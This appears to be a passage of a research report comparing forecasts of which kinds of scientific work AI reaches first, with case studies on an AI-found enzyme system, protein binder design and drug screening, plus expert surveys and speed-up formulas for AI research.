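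One possible explanation is that *p* differs. A large program may contain many undiscovered flaws, and finding any one of them counts as a success. By contrast, to set a record, an AI system has to improve on everything people have already tried. For example, the matrix-multiplication exponent measures how the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. Mathematicians have lowered the best proved value six times since 2010, but only from 2.3737 to 2.3713.

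This explanation fits the formula but weakens the forecast. If *p* can vary this much between tasks with equally low checking costs, we can't predict from the cost of checking alone which task AI will reach first.

Secrecy may also explain part of the result. AI produced Google's faster kernel and a more efficient way for OpenAI's models to generate text, but neither appears in the seven public records. Anthropic has restricted how much Claude Fable 5 will help outsiders develop leading language models, which could also slow public progress. Some of the measures are updated infrequently. Gurobi, which makes optimisation software, reports its gains once a year, so an acceleration in 2026 might not show up until the next release.

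Supporters of the tier-by-tier forecast can explain METR's ranking more simply. Searching software for flaws usually applies known methods, while a faster algorithm often needs a new one, so vulnerabilities should come first. But people also break many of these records by tuning existing methods, which is first-tier work, so METR's comparison doesn't settle the matter.

### The enzyme system that Claude agents found

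In laboratory science, a single project can include both cheap and expensive checks. One example is the system of 950 Claude agents that Anthropic announced in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the result as an autonomous discovery, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how scientists asked AI agents to look for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input. They scored 3,564 families of genes that might work with the enzymes and sent the scientists 19 reports.

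One report came from an agent that noticed a repeating pattern in the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The system it described, which Anthropic calls ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene of unknown function and a row of DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

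The agents did more than a standard search would have. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, point out that conventional software sorts sequences by features people choose in advance, so it misses other oddities. Normally an expert has to spot those by reading the sequences, and no expert can read billions of them.

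Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. According to Constantin, the scientists still need to show that the enzyme does anything and that it acts on these RNAs. Anthropic formed the research group in the spring, so the whole project took less than seven months, including less than a day for the agents' search.

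By the definitions used here, this is a routine experiment. The agents applied known methods to a question that people had posed, although they noticed something nobody had told them to look for. ART might lead to a new technique, but that could take a long time. Researchers first described CRISPR's repeats in 1987 but did not turn the system into a programmable tool for cutting DNA until 2012.

### Who deserves the credit

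Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had already found the pattern. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that the researchers date their work on these structures to 2022. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre's claim is based on unpublished doctoral work, which makes it hard for outsiders to assess.

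The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had also shared its research with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) says Anthropic denies this, but Mestre has stopped using Claude.

If Mestre's team found the pattern first, the agents' result is less original, though the agents may still have reached it independently. If the team's ideas reached the agents, the result is also less autonomous. OpenAI faced a similar question about its Navier–Stokes proof. In both cases, outsiders would need to examine the company's training data to be sure.

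Other biologists object that the finding is minor. One argued, in a widely shared post endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. But Feng Zhang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a pioneer of CRISPR, saw this as an exciting example of AI agents contributing to a biological discovery.

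Duede and Friedman distinguish between revealing a gap in knowledge and bridging it. The agents revealed a gap, because biologists can now ask what ART does. Duede and Friedman also reject the view that only someone with understanding or self-awareness can make a discovery. If they are right, the agents could deserve credit for finding the pattern even though nobody has yet bridged the gap.

This division of work fits the forecast that AI will first make the contributions that are easiest to check. A computer can confirm in seconds that a row of repeats exists, and the agents handled that part in a day. Finding out what the repeats do requires experiments that nobody has finished. Anthropic's laboratory has also published the first three-dimensional structure of a vault particle from cells without a nucleus, and says that Claude helped at each step.

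### Protein design and chemistry

A month before the ART announcement, Anthropic published an experiment with a clearer success rate, in which it asked Claude to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets.

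Two outside laboratories tested the protein designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) were confirmed as binders, compared with 10 to 15% in typical protein design work.

At a success rate of 27%, a laboratory has to test about four designs for each binder it confirms, compared with seven to ten at a rate of 10 to 15%. Some targets are much easier than others, so the two rates may not be comparable. If they are, Claude cut the laboratory cost of each binder by a factor of 1.8 to 2.7.

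Nobody appears to claim that they designed these proteins before Claude did. But as Enterprise DNA points out, Claude used existing design tools, so the developers of those tools deserve some of the credit. Designing a binder with known tools counts here as a routine experiment, even when the protein itself is new.

In a chemistry task from the same announcement, Claude analysed measurements of a sample and wrote a report in less than 25 minutes. Anthropic compared this with a laboratory whose report arrived four days after the first measurement. But The Next Web says a chemist needs only 30 to 60 minutes for each sample, so most of the four days must have been spent on something else. Claude was perhaps twice as fast at the analysis itself.

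AI was used in chemical analysis long before language models existed. King describes DENDRAL, a Stanford program from the 1960s and 1970s that worked out the structures of molecules from laboratory measurements. In the 1980s, the program BACON rediscovered forms of well-known scientific laws by looking for quantities whose ratios or products stayed constant. A computer can quickly check whether an equation fits existing data, which may be why researchers tried using AI for this kind of physics so early. Rediscovering known laws did not show that AI could find new ones, however.

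### Testing possible drugs

Medical results can pass several checks before anyone knows whether they matter. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes two systems, both published in *Nature* in May 2026, that suggested possible treatments.

Google's Co-Scientist uses several agents that propose, criticise and refine hypotheses. It suggested existing medicines and other compounds that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Researchers chose some of these to test on laboratory-grown cells. One compound, KIRA6, was more active against one type of leukaemia cell than against two others.

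Robin also interprets experimental results and suggests what to do next. For dry macular degeneration, which damages central vision, it proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris. After researchers ran the first experiments, Robin recommended measuring which genes became active in cells treated with one compound. A gene that helps move fats out of cells was more active in the treated cells. Robin then suggested two more drug candidates, and one had the same effect on the gene.

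In both cases the AI applied known methods to a disease that people had chosen, so these are routine experiments. The laboratory tests confirmed that the compounds affect cells, which is relatively easy to establish. Thakur emphasises that cell tests cannot show whether a treatment is safe and effective in people. Showing this requires clinical trials, which can last for years. A result described as "confirmed in the laboratory" has therefore often passed only the easiest of the checks it needs.

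### Robotic laboratories

Robots can lower the cost of checking. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The robot scientist Adam did this to study yeast genes, and its successor Eve did it to test compounds in early drug discovery. King, who helped build both, sees Eve as the model for today's self-driving laboratories in chemistry, biology and materials science.

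Researchers no longer need to own the robots that run their experiments. Adaptyv, one of the companies that tested Claude's binders, lets people and AI agents submit protein designs online, then tests them with automated equipment. An agent can therefore order an experiment almost as easily as it can run a program, though the results take much longer to arrive.

Automation lowers *v* in the formula and allows more tests at once. If it cut the cost of the laboratory check from $20,000 to $2,000, a confirmed result would cost $41,000 instead of $401,000. But robots do not make cells grow or diseases develop faster, and most self-driving laboratories can run only the kinds of experiment they were built for. Automation should help most with work that needs many similar tests and least with work that needs a new kind of test.

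### Comparing the two forecasts

The grid below sorts cases by tier and by how hard they are to check. Some placements are debatable. Reproducing a study, for example, is easier to check than most new experiments because there is a published answer.

| Tier | Cheap and quick to check | Slow or expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Routine experiments | Software vulnerabilities: found in large numbers. Short research proofs: nine out of ten correct | Published studies: 14% fully reproduced. The function of ART: unknown |
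| Technique invention | AlphaEvolve's scheduling method: in use at Google. Training methods for ten alignment failures: all improved on the untrained model | A general training method as good as SDPO: the best model achieved 15% of the gain |
| Paradigm-level theory | General relativity from older texts: a small model failed, and no capable model has taken a fair test | Quantum gravity: a candidate framework with AI help, not yet accepted |

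The most useful comparison is between new techniques that are easy to check and routine experiments that are hard to check. In machine learning, AI agents found training methods that helped with all ten alignment failures, but they still cannot reliably reproduce published studies. This order is the opposite of the tier-by-tier forecast for a single field. The evidence would be stronger if many of the alignment agents' methods had not been adapted from known ones.

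Which forecast does better also depends on what "reached" means. Adam carried out routine laboratory experiments in the 2000s, well before AlphaEvolve invented its scheduling method. The tier-by-tier forecast gets that order right if a single success is enough, but the checkability forecast does better if the standard is reliable success.

AI may also be behind in laboratory work because it cannot handle equipment itself. Tasks that need no laboratory help separate this explanation from the difficulty of checking. One such task is choosing a good research question, which is very hard to check. The best model on the TASTE benchmark agreed with experts only 60% of the time. That fits the checkability forecast, although models may find this task difficult for other reasons.

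The evidence fits the checkability forecast less well across tiers within the same column, where the forecast predicts no difference. On MLS-Bench, where a program scores everything, agents were better at tuning existing methods than at inventing new ones. Similarly, experts found many impressive uses of known tools in the October mathematics papers, but fewer new techniques and no new theory, even though Lean can check a proof whether or not it introduces new ideas. This may partly reflect the problems themselves, because new theories are also rare in human mathematics.

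The famous proofs of 2026 are weaker evidence for the checkability forecast than they seem, because many may have used known techniques. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis could become strong evidence if mathematicians find a new technique in it.

The checkability forecast fits the evidence better, but its claim that the tier makes no difference is probably wrong. Easier checking lowers *v* and often raises *p* through training, while work in a higher tier seems to have a lower *p*. When checking is easy, AI can succeed despite a low *p* because it can try thousands of candidates that fail. But easy checking does not help if AI never generates a correct candidate, which remains possible for paradigm-level theory.

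## What experts and forecasters expect

Few surveys about AI include separate questions about different kinds of research. Those that do show the order in which experts expected AI to reach each kind, and some of their predictions can now be checked against what has happened.

### The AI Impacts survey

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. Each person estimated when AI could feasibly do four of 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could spend less than a year building an AI system to do it, even if none chose to. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged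 the curves and used the year in which the average reached 50% as the forecast.

By that measure, respondents expected 33 of the tasks to be feasible within ten years, including finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software. One of the other six was wiring a house. The remaining five were research tasks, listed here in the order of the survey's chart, which appears to run from earliest to latest:

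| Task | What AI has to do without further human help | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the laws of a virtual world | Explore a simulated world and write down its equations | Small models predicted orbits but never wrote down the law |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | Reproduce a study from a leading conference | Unreliable, even with the original code, data and trained model |
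| Write a machine learning paper | Turn a one-sentence question into a study that a leading conference could accept | A workshop paper passed review in 2025, but reviewers rejected two more ambitious papers in 2026 |
| Prove publishable theorems | Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | AI proves such theorems, but people usually pose the questions |
| Solve a famous problem | Solve one from a list such as the Millennium Prize Problems | OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026 |

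In the chart, respondents' forecast for the famous problem falls after 2047, the year by which they gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecast was more than 20 years too late, and this task, which they expected to come last, has the clearest success of the five.

The questions' different standards explain part of this. AI has to solve the famous problem only once, while the theorem question requires it to succeed routinely and to come up with the theorems itself. That should have made the famous problem look easier, but few respondents would have compared the two, because each saw only four tasks.

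Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do either mathematical task. The arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 does not seem to have changed their view of mathematics. Among people who gave dates, the average forecast for publishable theorems was almost the same in 2023 as in 2022, although it was uncertain by about seven years either way. By contrast, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task was more than 12 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022.

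### The Millennium Prize Problems

A more recent forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the answers of 277 experts who took part between 18 August and 15 September 2025. They estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem:

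| By | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 60% |

Members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

Experts who gave high probabilities often pointed out that mathematics has a clear structure and that people can verify the results. Those who gave low ones often said that the problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs. One thought AI could get new results with known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy.

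OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year after the survey closed, which favours the experts who emphasised verification. If the proof turns out to need only known techniques, the other experts were wrong to assume that a famous problem must need a new theory, but they may still be right about how well AI creates new theories.

Many sceptics thought that the Clay Institute's two-year wait before awarding a prize made 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, so their low forecasts partly reflected how quickly the institute would act.

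Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a much more accurate forecast than the median expert. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might need a year to a year and a half. OpenAI solved it about 20 months after he spoke. Sceptics on the panel could cite the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems.

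On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks about a Millennium problem and requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The median date moved in the wrong direction, from December 2033 in January 2025 to December 2035 by June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof. Only 17 people had made a forecast by that June, so the shift may reflect a few new participants.

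### Which parts of AI research go first

Researchers have agreed more about which parts of AI research will be automated first. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight of them how AI might automate their work over the next five years. All eight expected engineering tasks, such as coding and debugging, to drive that automation. They considered hypotheses and planning just as important, but spent far more of their time on engineering.

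The participants disagreed about the pace of automation. Two expected that within five years agents would implement and run experiments from a description in ordinary language. Four expected assistants that would be helpful but could fully automate few tasks, and two expected only a modest effect. One participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

Owen also showed them sample tasks, such as replacing one component of a language model and measuring the effect. Six of the eight thought that agents that could do such tasks would automate a substantial share of their working hours, but six also doubted that AI could do them soon. By July 2026, agents were running hundreds of experiments from a written research question, so the two most optimistic researchers had been right, about three years in advance.

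The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, brought together company researchers, forecasters and policy experts in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants agreed that leading companies already used their best models to help build better ones, that a sudden, extreme acceleration in progress was possible, and that governments and companies should prepare for it. They disagreed about how likely such an acceleration was, and about whether progress would speed up or level off.

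Toner and colleagues arrange the work of AI research in four steps, roughly from the easiest to automate to the hardest:

1. Software and hardware engineering.
2. Conducting experiments.
3. Ideation, such as proposing experiments and deciding what the results mean.
4. Strategy and leadership, such as setting priorities.

Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the last two steps. Tests such as InnovationEval and TASTE have since begun to cover them. Toner and colleagues also warn that evidence of progress on the hardest steps may appear only shortly before AI can do everything.

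They describe four ways that automation could unfold:

- Explosion. AI does a growing share of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next one until people play almost no part.
- Fizzle. AI does a growing share, but the research produces too little for the improvements to build on each other.
- Bottlenecks. AI speeds up some tasks, and the tasks it can't do limit the overall pace.
- Expanding work. Progress may be very fast, but people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

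New evidence may not settle whether progress will be fast or slow, because each side can explain away results that don't fit its forecast. People who expect fast progress can blame the surrounding software when a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard. If AI automates more tasks, people who expect slow progress can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and assess, which is the checkability forecast applied to AI research.

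### The milestones in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, turns a similar order into a timetable. It has three milestones on the way to an AI that exceeds people at everything:

- A superhuman coder can do the coding of the best engineer at an AI company, but faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for all the mental work of AI research, including choosing experiments.
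- A superintelligent AI researcher is far better at AI research than the best human.

In the scenario, a company has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and reaches the other two milestones before the end of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that people working without AI would probably need about four years to get from the first milestone to the second, and about 19 years from the second to the third. They assumed that AI would make research about 5 times faster at the first milestone, 25 times at the second and 250 times at the third, which shortens these gaps to months. Four years of work takes just under ten months at 5 times the normal speed and about two months at 25 times.

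The short gaps therefore depend on the assumed speed-ups. In December 2025 the group released a new model that predicted full automation of coding several years later than its earlier one, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

In both versions, coding comes before research judgement, as Owen's interviews and CSET's four steps would suggest. This order fits both the tier-by-tier forecast and the checkability forecast, since code is also easier to test than a choice of experiment, so it doesn't favour one forecast over the other.

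### Predictions from AI companies

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made one of the boldest dated predictions. He gave at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor, would be possible by the end of 2028. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought a less advanced model might train its successor within a year or two.

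Clark believes that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas but may not need them to advance AI research. In Clark's view, the field usually advances when people scale up a working system, fix what breaks and scale it up again. Ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare exceptions. If Clark is right, AI could automate most AI research by running routine experiments and developing modest new techniques, although progress would be slower than with major new ideas.

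Clark's evidence is strongest for work that a program can score. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce a paper's results with its original code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. RECLAIM found that agents do much worse when the code is missing. Clark also cites PostTrainBench, where agents try to improve small language models with further training. The best agents scored 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had trained.

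Clark's prediction will be hard to score. A company could have a system that "could plausibly" build its successor and still keep people involved, for safety or because the training run is expensive. Clark works for a company that sells these systems, although he says he reached his conclusion reluctantly.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described two company targets in October 2025. He said it was plausible to have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026).

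On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target, an AI research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

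The claim is believable, but OpenAI chose the target, the definition and the measurements. The definition includes no required success rate or limit on help. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, though a human intern would probably need help too. High-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced, and people still set the research priorities.

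The second target is much harder. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher would be able to set its own research questions. The TASTE results suggest that this ability has the weakest evidence of progress. OpenAI has allowed 18 months to get from running assigned experiments to choosing what to study.

### Were forecasters wrong about the pace or the order?

Several other forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. In November and December 2025, LEAP asked experts about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

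That miss is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five, and the four leading models had already solved three between them.

LEAP's experts also underestimated METR's time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

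The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters expected this by 2028 and the public by 2037. AI may have reached this level already. If the working week in METR's November update means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, METR's formula gives an 80% horizon of at least eight hours whenever *β*, the steepness of the curve, is 0.86 or more.

Not everyone has been too cautious. Clark mentions that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought it reasonable to expect 100-hour tasks by the end of 2026, a forecast that now looks somewhat high. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a survey about AI progress in 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated companies' revenue. They were forecasting only one year ahead, and many of them probably follow AI closely.

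Events forecast at 10% should happen about one time in ten, so the Millennium result alone does not show that LEAP's experts were badly calibrated. Their misses on programming and time horizons were in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But all three misses stem from the same general improvement in models, so they are weaker evidence of poor calibration than three independent mistakes would be.

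Forecasters were more accurate about the order in which AI would take on tasks within AI research. Engineering came first, as Owen's eight researchers had all expected, and AI still lags at choosing research questions. But some people close to the work misjudged where agents would fail, as the collaborators did before the July 2026 study that ended in two rejected papers.

Experts were wrong about the order in which AI would reach milestones in different fields. Respondents to AI Impacts' survey expected AI to replicate a machine learning paper well before it solved a famous mathematical problem, but it has solved one and still can't reliably replicate papers. Part of the reason is that Lean can check mathematical proofs automatically, and no equivalent tool exists for replications.

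In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made discoveries by connecting facts, as a well-read person might. OpenAI's model has since made such a connection in mathematics, where it solved two distant problems with the same tool. But Patel's example was a medical cure, and if a model noticed one, researchers would still need laboratory tests and clinical trials to find out whether it worked.

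### How question wording affects the answer

Small changes to a question can move a forecast by decades. In these three comparisons, the two versions ask about the same event or very similar ones:

| What changes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| People give a year for each probability, or a probability for each year | Machines outperform people at every task in 17 years | In 34 years |
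| Machines can do every task, or every occupation | 2047 | 2116 |
| A prediction market offers long periods, or five-year periods | 55% chance that AI solves a Millennium problem in 2025–2029 | 31% |

The first two rows come from the AI Impacts survey. Respondents expected machines to take over the job of AI researcher after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which makes little sense if a job consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but the occupation questions came after others about specific jobs, which may have made respondents think of obstacles to automation.

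The third row compares two markets that the same person created in July 2025. *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* offered one five-year period followed by periods of 20 years or more. The other market, which was nearly identical, divided the years up to 2050 into five-year periods. People tend to spread their probability across the options they see, so the extra later periods probably drew some probability away from the first period.

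Forecasters are also sometimes asked about something other than AI. LEAP asked its panel to predict what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, then presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. titotal, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that many respondents had probably misunderstood the question. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks everyone would recognise it, should think it most likely that almost nobody will choose "rapid". LEAP corrected its wording but maintained that the main findings held.

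The panel's median forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence is also the year when experts expect most panellists to agree that such a system exists, if they ever do. That agreement could come years after the system itself.

None of these surveys compares tiers of research that are equally hard to check. AI Impacts came closest with its question about the virtual world, because finding that world's laws resembles creating a theory and a computer could check the equations almost immediately. Respondents expected AI to find such laws before it could replicate a paper. However, the survey gave Newton's laws as an example, so a system could pass by rediscovering a theory physicists already have. A more informative survey would have respondents predict when AI will find a new proof technique that Lean can check, and when it will replicate a laboratory study that takes a year to confirm.

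## What each tier does to the speed of research

*AI 2027* and similar timetables assume that AI will make research many times faster. The speedup depends on which work AI takes over. Automating routine experiments frees the time researchers spend on them, new techniques make later work more productive, and new theories change which questions there are to study.

### The bottleneck formula

Let *f* be the share of a project's time that AI affects, and let *s* be how many times faster AI makes that share. The rest of the work takes as long as before, so

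speed-up factor = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it for programs in which only some of the steps can run in parallel.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which routine experiments take 70. If AI runs the experiments ten times faster, they take 7 days and the other work still takes 30. The project then takes 37 days, so it goes 2.7 times as fast. Even if the experiments took no time at all, the project would still take 30 days, so speeding them up can make it at most about 3.3 times as fast.

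| Share of the work affected | How much faster that share becomes | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 times | 2.7 |
| 70% | 52 times | 3.2 |
| 85% | 10 times | 4.3 |
| 70% | 10 times, but the other 30% takes twice as long | 1.5 |

The second row uses a real figure from a recurring test, reported by Tom's Hardware, in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. The speedup rose from about three times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A gain that large on one kind of task does little to speed up a whole project once the remaining work takes up most of the time. A tenfold gain across more of the work, as in the third row, helps more.

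The last row shows what happens if faster work creates more work elsewhere. Peer review may be an example. Iyer points out in *Does AI speed up research?* that AI makes papers much quicker to write, while journals already take more than 100 days on average to review them and the number of reviewers grows slowly.

The formula can also be used to test ambitious claims. In March 2026, the median respondent to a survey of Anthropic's staff reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one literal reading, that AI helps as much as making every employee work four times as fast, and calls it very unlikely. Under the formula, a fourfold speed-up is possible only if AI affects more than 75% of the work.

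### A task list for AI research

Applying the formula requires values for *f* and *s*, and public estimates of both are rough. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a way to get better ones. O\*NET is a database that breaks down about 1,000 US jobs into tasks, and economists use it to study automation. Its tasks are too broad for estimating *f* and *s*. For example, one task for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software.

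Epoch AI's first version divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems. It rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it all with little or no human involvement). At level 2, AI speeds up parts of a task but a person directs most of the work. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request and a person approves the result.

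The ratings are subjective, and they measure how much AI does, not how much time it saves, so researchers would still need to find out how long each task takes. The list could also go out of date, because automation may create new tasks and remove old ones. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise results, which AI systems might not need to do if they can share results in other ways. But a list would show whether a benchmark with rising scores covers most of a researcher's job or only a small part of it. Epoch AI also split up the tasks that need research taste, because people disagree most about those.

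### Limits on computing power

The bottleneck formula covers researchers' time only. In AI research, experiments also use computing power, and faster researchers may have to wait for it. A simple way to include this is

output = *A* × *L*^½ × *C*^½,

where *L* is the amount of research labour, *C* is the computing power available for experiments and *A* is how productive the two are together. The equal exponents mean that output depends equally on labour and computing power. If *C* stays fixed, a 2.7-fold gain in labour raises output only 1.6-fold, and a 4.3-fold gain raises it 2.1-fold.

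The true exponents are uncertain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that puts them at 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. With those exponents, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research through labour alone. Kwa also notes that computing power is tripling every year, which by itself raises annual output about 1.6-fold. Some of the progress that people attribute to AI assistance would therefore have happened anyway.

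In other sciences, the equivalent of *C* is a resource such as instruments, animals or patients, whose supply may grow far more slowly than computing power.

### What each tier changes

AI that runs routine experiments acts on *L*. It speeds up one share of the work, and the benefit lasts as long as someone keeps paying for the AI.

A new technique raises *A*, and everyone who adopts it benefits in later projects. SDPO, for example, matched an older training method's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. If generating answers used all of an experiment's computing power, the same machines could run four times as many experiments, which would double output in the formula above. Gains from techniques also compound, so ten techniques that each make research 5% more productive raise output 1.6-fold, as much as the 2.7-fold gain in labour does. But many techniques add less than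 5%. The kernel that AlphaEvolve found cut the training time of Google's models by 1%, and doubling the speed of training would take about 70 such gains.

AlphaFold shows how large an effect a technique can have. According to Iyer, researchers had determined about 170,000 protein structures by experiment in 50 years, and there are now predictions for more than 200 million. Biologists use the predictions to choose which experiments to run. The laboratory work did not change, so biology as a whole has sped up far less than the number of available structures has grown.

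AI may also run out of techniques within its reach. Iyer describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that compares improving an algorithm to picking apples. A robot picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people had missed, but leaves the higher ones. In March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a skilled person's work. Running an agent twice does not yield two weeks' worth, because the first run has already found most of the improvements within the agent's ability. A more capable AI can find harder improvements, so one generation's limit may not apply to the next.

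A new theory does not fit the formula, because a speed-up factor compares how long the same work takes with and without AI, while a paradigm-level theory changes which work is worth doing. Before Mendel, someone could have bred plants a hundred times faster and collected a hundred times as many records without knowing that the ratios among the offspring mattered. A new theory opens up a new set of possible discoveries, but it may slow a field down at first, as researchers replace methods and training that suited the old theory.

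### Shifting towards cheap work

Economists have a standard reply to the bottleneck formula, which is that people change what they do when prices change. If experiments become ten times faster, a researcher can test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Kwa uses a formula that allows for this:

speed-up factor = (*f* × *s*^(σ − 1) + 1 − *f*)^(1 / (σ − 1))

The new term, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. When σ is 0, neither can replace the other and the formula becomes the bottleneck formula. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches *s*^*f*. With *f* = 0.7 and *s* = 10, the speed-up factor is 2.7 when σ is 0, about 5.0 when σ is 1 and 7.3 when σ is 2.

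Kwa estimates researchers' gain from a figure that Anthropic published. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, the amount of code could at most double, however fast AI made coding. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers can, to some extent, substitute coding for other work.

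| σ | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The overall gain is close to 2.8 whether coding has become extremely fast or only moderately fast. If it has become extremely fast, researchers must have moved on to other work, since they would otherwise have produced even more code. They must be spending nearly all their time on coding if it has become only moderately fast. With computing power fixed and Greenblatt's exponents, a gain of 2.8 would make research about 1.8 times as fast.

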